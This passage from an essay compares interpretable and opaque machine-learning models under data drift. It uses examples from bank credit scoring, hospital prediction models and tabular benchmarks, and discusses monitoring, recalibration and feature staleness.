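These loans ran for 24 months, and the bank could not be sure that someone had repaid until the term was over. By the time it knew the outcomes for the first 5,000 customers, it would have been considering roughly the 40,000th. The tree's advantage was disappearing by the time the bank could have started using it.

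This is a good reason to distrust small leads on random test sets, but it is poor evidence about opacity because Hand's complex model is a single decision tree, a standard type of interpretable model. He also shows only that the complex model's lead shrinks, which is a weaker result than if it had become less accurate than the simple one.

*Drift Happens* (2026) reports something similar for networks that classify images and text. Networks built on a frozen encoder, which is trained in advance and then left unchanged, were less accurate at first than those trained end to end, but their performance declined more steadily. The paper attributes this to the encoder's coarser representation of the data. Coarseness may well help against drift, but these encoders are as opaque as any other deep network.

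### Nine years in veterans' hospitals

The most direct long-term comparison of interpretable and opaque models is evidence against the claim that opaque models are more easily broken by drift. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis and colleagues (2017) fitted seven models to 2003 admissions at US veterans' hospitals to predict which patients would suffer sudden kidney damage during their stay. They then tested the models, without refitting, on admissions from each of the next nine years.

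All seven models kept their ability to rank patients, with AUCs of around 0.75, according to *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*. But the injury rate fell from 7.7% of patients to 6.2%, and the models predicted too many cases. This error grew over the years in the regressions but stayed small in the random forest and the neural network. The models' calibration diverged when the relationships between features and outcome changed, which is concept drift in the strict sense.

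One reason a rigid model can do worse is that its fit depends on the mix of cases. The bank's straight-line model of age predicts default rates of 5.3%, 4.8% and 4.3% for the three age groups, which are right on average for the old mix of ages. If the share of under-30s doubles to 40% and the relation between age and default stays the same, the model predicts an overall default rate of 4.9%, but the true rate is 5.6%. A boosted model that had learned the three true rates would predict 5.6%, as would the scorecard with bands.

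So the forest and the network probably did well because they were flexible, not because they were opaque. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, a thesis on the same hospitals, also covers deaths within 30 days of admission. For that outcome, a ridge regression, which is a readable model, drifted about as little as the random forest.

Transparency doesn't prevent drift. EuroSCORE is a regression-based score with published weights that predicts whether patients will die in hospital after heart surgery. According to *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, its predicted death rate in Great Britain and Ireland rose from 5.6% to 7.6% between 2001 and 2011, while the actual rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. A fixed formula's average prediction can rise only if its inputs change, so the patients' recorded risk factors must have worsened even as their survival improved.

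Other hospital studies favour regression. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a review, describes Iwagami and colleagues' study of hospital readmissions, which compares models' *calibration slopes* in later periods. The slope is 1 when predictions are spread out correctly, and below 1 when high predictions are too high and low ones too low. Logistic regression stayed close to 1, while boosted trees and random forests had slopes of 0.88 to 0.93. But a low slope is also a common sign of overfitting, so the tree-based models may have been overconfident from the start.

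An opaque model can predict risk poorly at a new hospital even when it still ranks patients well. In *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification*, a random forest for thyroid cancer had an AUC of nearly 0.90 at a second hospital, but its calibration slope was 0.304, and only 61 cases occurred for every 100 it predicted. The comparison did not include an interpretable model, so it does not show whether one would have performed better there.

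### Other groups and later dates

TableShift tests 19 methods on 15 yes–no tasks, mostly by training them on some groups, such as regions or schools, and testing them on others. On home-equity loans, the best tuned boosted model lost 22.6 percentage points of accuracy when Gardner and colleagues applied it to borrowers at a different level of credit risk. But they chose tasks on which strong models lose accuracy, so the losses they report are not typical.

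Across all tasks and methods in TableShift, accuracy before the shift had a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy after it. Much of this may be because easy tasks stay easy. None of the methods designed to withstand shifts consistently beat ordinary boosted trees and neural networks. TableShift includes no glass-box model, so its results can't show whether opacity makes a difference.

The benchmark by Billa and colleagues has the opposite gap, because it contains only readable models. For numeric outcomes, they removed a quarter of the outcome range from the training data, for example the highest values, and tested the models on those cases. Explainable boosting machines stayed at the top, along with symbolic regression and a neural version of the GAM. Decision trees and regressions on powers and products of the features fell in the ranking. A tree predicts averages of past outcomes, so it can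 never predict a value above the highest one it has seen, while powers can produce extreme predictions outside the familiar range. This tests a change in outcomes rather than concept drift, but it shows that readable models differ a lot in how they handle unfamiliar data.

BeyondArena, introduced in *Beyond IID* (2026), includes both opaque and glass-box models, although its only glass boxes are linear and logistic regression. *Beyond IID* tests models on three kinds of data split. Random splits suit finding fraud among past transactions, while splits by date suit stopping fraud in new ones. Grouped splits hold back whole groups, such as a hospital or a country.

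Tuned neural networks did best on both the splits by date and the grouped splits. The linear model did not catch up on the splits by date, although it should have if opacity made models fragile. The tabular foundation models, which lead on random splits, fell behind tuned older models on both kinds of split, though on the splits by date the main reason was the size of the tables. Of the data sets split by date, 57% have more than 100,000 training rows, compared with 8% of the others, and the foundation models do badly on very large tables. Once the analysis allowed for size, grouped splits still made a significant difference, but splits by date did not.

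Prior Labs found that TabPFN-3.5, a newer foundation model, matched the best older models on both grouped and dated splits of up to 100,000 rows, though tuned neural networks still led when larger tables were included. *Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data* (2025) cites work showing that boosted trees remain competitive on dated splits if analysts adapt the training procedure.

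Some models hardly need retraining. *Tree Boosting Methods for Balanced and Imbalanced Classification* (2025) compares a boosted risk-assessment model trained once with models retrained for each of five later batches of data. Both approaches had an average F1 of 0.87, though the model trained once declined slightly in the last two batches.

In the cleanest comparison of interpretable and opaque models, Bin Tareaf and colleagues took their ten heart attack models, fitted to the 2022 telephone survey, and applied them unchanged to 430,755 people from the 2023 survey. Every model's AUC fell by between 0.0009 and 0.0016. The explainable boosting machine lost the most and a neural network and TabICL the least, but the differences are too small to matter in practice. The researchers had also set each model's threshold to detect at least 85% of past heart attacks, and in 2023 the same thresholds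 detected between 85.5% and 86.2%.

This shows that opaque models can go a year without performing worse, but it is a weak test of drift because there was hardly any. When the researchers fitted a new explainable boosting machine to the 2023 answers, its curves matched the old ones within their margins of error.

### Noticing a change

A bank can do most of its monitoring without reading the model. It can compare this month's applicants with last year's on the day they apply, but this would miss the change among young borrowers because their numbers stayed the same. To detect that change, the bank needs loan outcomes, which arrive slowly. It learns of defaults as they happen but can't count a loan as repaid until the end of the term, so the earliest results contain too many defaults.

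The bank also has to know which groups to compare. If nobody thinks to compare age groups, the bank can search for the fault by fitting a small decision tree to the differences between predicted and actual outcomes. With enough loans, that tree would split at age 30 whether the original model was a scorecard or a thousand boosted trees.

After drift, a readable model makes it easier to find what changed. An analyst who refits the scorecard sees one weight rise from 1.034 to 1.661 while the others stay the same. Two versions of a boosted model differ in thousands of places, partly because of ordinary variation between refits. The analyst can still compare partial dependence plots for the two versions, but these plots can hide a change that affects only a combination of features.

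Being able to read a model is most useful before any outcomes arrive. Suppose the government ends a scheme that helped young people with their debts. A loan officer who can see the model's weight on "under 30" knows immediately that it is probably too low, up to two years before the last of the new loans mature. With a black box, she could test how the model treats young people by giving it invented applications, but this takes longer and may miss some combinations of inputs.

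She may also need to understand why outcomes have changed. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department* points out that using a model can alter the links between features and outcomes. If a hospital gives extra care to the patients its model marks as high-risk, more of them survive, and the model appears to predict too many deaths. An analyst who responded by lowering these patients' predicted risk would recreate the fault in the pneumonia model, where good treatment made asthma look harmless. She can't distinguish this from real drift by looking at outcomes alone. A visible curve doesn't explain the cause either, but it gives a doctor a specific relationship to question.

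### Editing a curve or moving a threshold

Bin Tareaf and colleagues also measured how much being able to edit a model helps in fixing a fault. Their fault was present from the start, but the same tools apply to faults caused by drift. With a single threshold for everybody, the explainable boosting machine detected about 75% of past heart attacks in women and 89% in men. XGBoost had almost the same gap, so readability had neither caused nor prevented it.

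The researchers tried several repairs, including editing the curves and heat maps that involve sex, and leaving the model unchanged but giving women and men different thresholds. The table shows averages over five runs, in which overall detection stayed at about 85%.

| Model and repair | Gap in detection between women and men | People without a heart attack correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| EBM, no repair | 12.8 points | 67.9% |
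| EBM, sex terms set to zero | 4.3 points | 64.8% |
| EBM, sex terms edited and a constant added for each sex | 1.0 point | 66.4% |
| EBM, separate thresholds | 1.3 points | 66.3% |
| XGBoost, no repair | 12.7 points | 67.9% |
| XGBoost, separate thresholds | 1.1 points | 66.4% |

Setting separate thresholds for men and women worked as well on the black box as editing did on the glass box. The successful edit partly does the same thing, because adding a constant to every woman's log-odds flags exactly the same people as lowering the threshold for women. Editing the terms without adding that constant left a third of the gap.

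With the readable model, the researchers could see why deleting sex wasn't enough, because its heat maps showed sex acting together with age, general health and smoking. They could also record each edit and undo it later. These benefits matter to a hospital that has to justify a change, but they didn't make the repaired predictions better. As a side effect, each repair increased the difference between the sexes in how often a positive result was correct, from 3.8 to 7.0 percentage points.

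For drift that affects everyone or an identifiable group, a correction on top of the model is often enough. *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset*, a systematic review, suggests that using few inputs and recalibrating locally help a model work in new hospitals more than a complex design does. Editing has a clearer advantage when a change affects one known term and there are too few new cases for a refit, since an expert can adjust that term by judgement.

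A tabular foundation model can be repaired in another way. It takes the past loans as input each time it predicts, so the bank can replace old loans with recent ones without retraining. *TabDivER* (2026) warns that the loans of past borrowers who most resemble the applicant may be out of date, so picking them isn't always wise. A more varied selection of rows raised TabPFN version 2's average AUC from 0.904 to 0.909 on industrial tables split by date.

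### Features that go out of date

Hand-built features can become stale even when the model that uses them is easy to refit. In the weight-of-evidence version of the scorecard, the bank's original values for the three age groups were −0.55, 0.49 and −0.40. After young borrowers' behavior changed, the values should be −0.94, 0.72 and −0.16. All three values change, although only one group behaved differently, because each value compares its group with all borrowers.

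If the bank refits the regression on the new loans but keeps the old column, the model predicts default rates of 11.7% for the youngest group and 9.7% for the oldest. The true rates are 14% and 7%. The old column gives the two groups similar values, and no weight on it can separate their predictions enough. A boosted model refitted to the raw ages would learn the new rates without a redesigned column.

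Borrowers can also make a feature less predictive by deliberately changing the behavior it measures. *Risk, Data, Alignment* (2026), a study of credit scoring in Kenya, includes an account from someone who worked on such models of customers learning that frequent transactions raised their credit limit. The lender responded by adding other features. A published scorecard would make such gaming easier, but these customers evidently learned how to raise their limit without one.

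Sometimes a feature disappears from the data. The US health survey dropped sleep duration from its core questions in 2023, so Bin Tareaf and colleagues could test their frozen models only on the 34 features that both years shared. The definition of the outcome can also change. Hand notes that lenders often count a customer as defaulting after three months of missed payments, and might prefer four if economic conditions changed. Every model fitted to the old definition would then be predicting an outcome the lender no longer used.

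Drift adds to the work of feature engineering. An employee of a large Kenyan bank said that the bank updated its models for every category of loan once a month. At that rate, an analyst who chose a readable scorecard's bands and recomputed its weights of evidence by hand would have to do so twelve times a year. An explainable boosting machine can relearn its curves in minutes, but their readability is useful only if someone reads them after every update.
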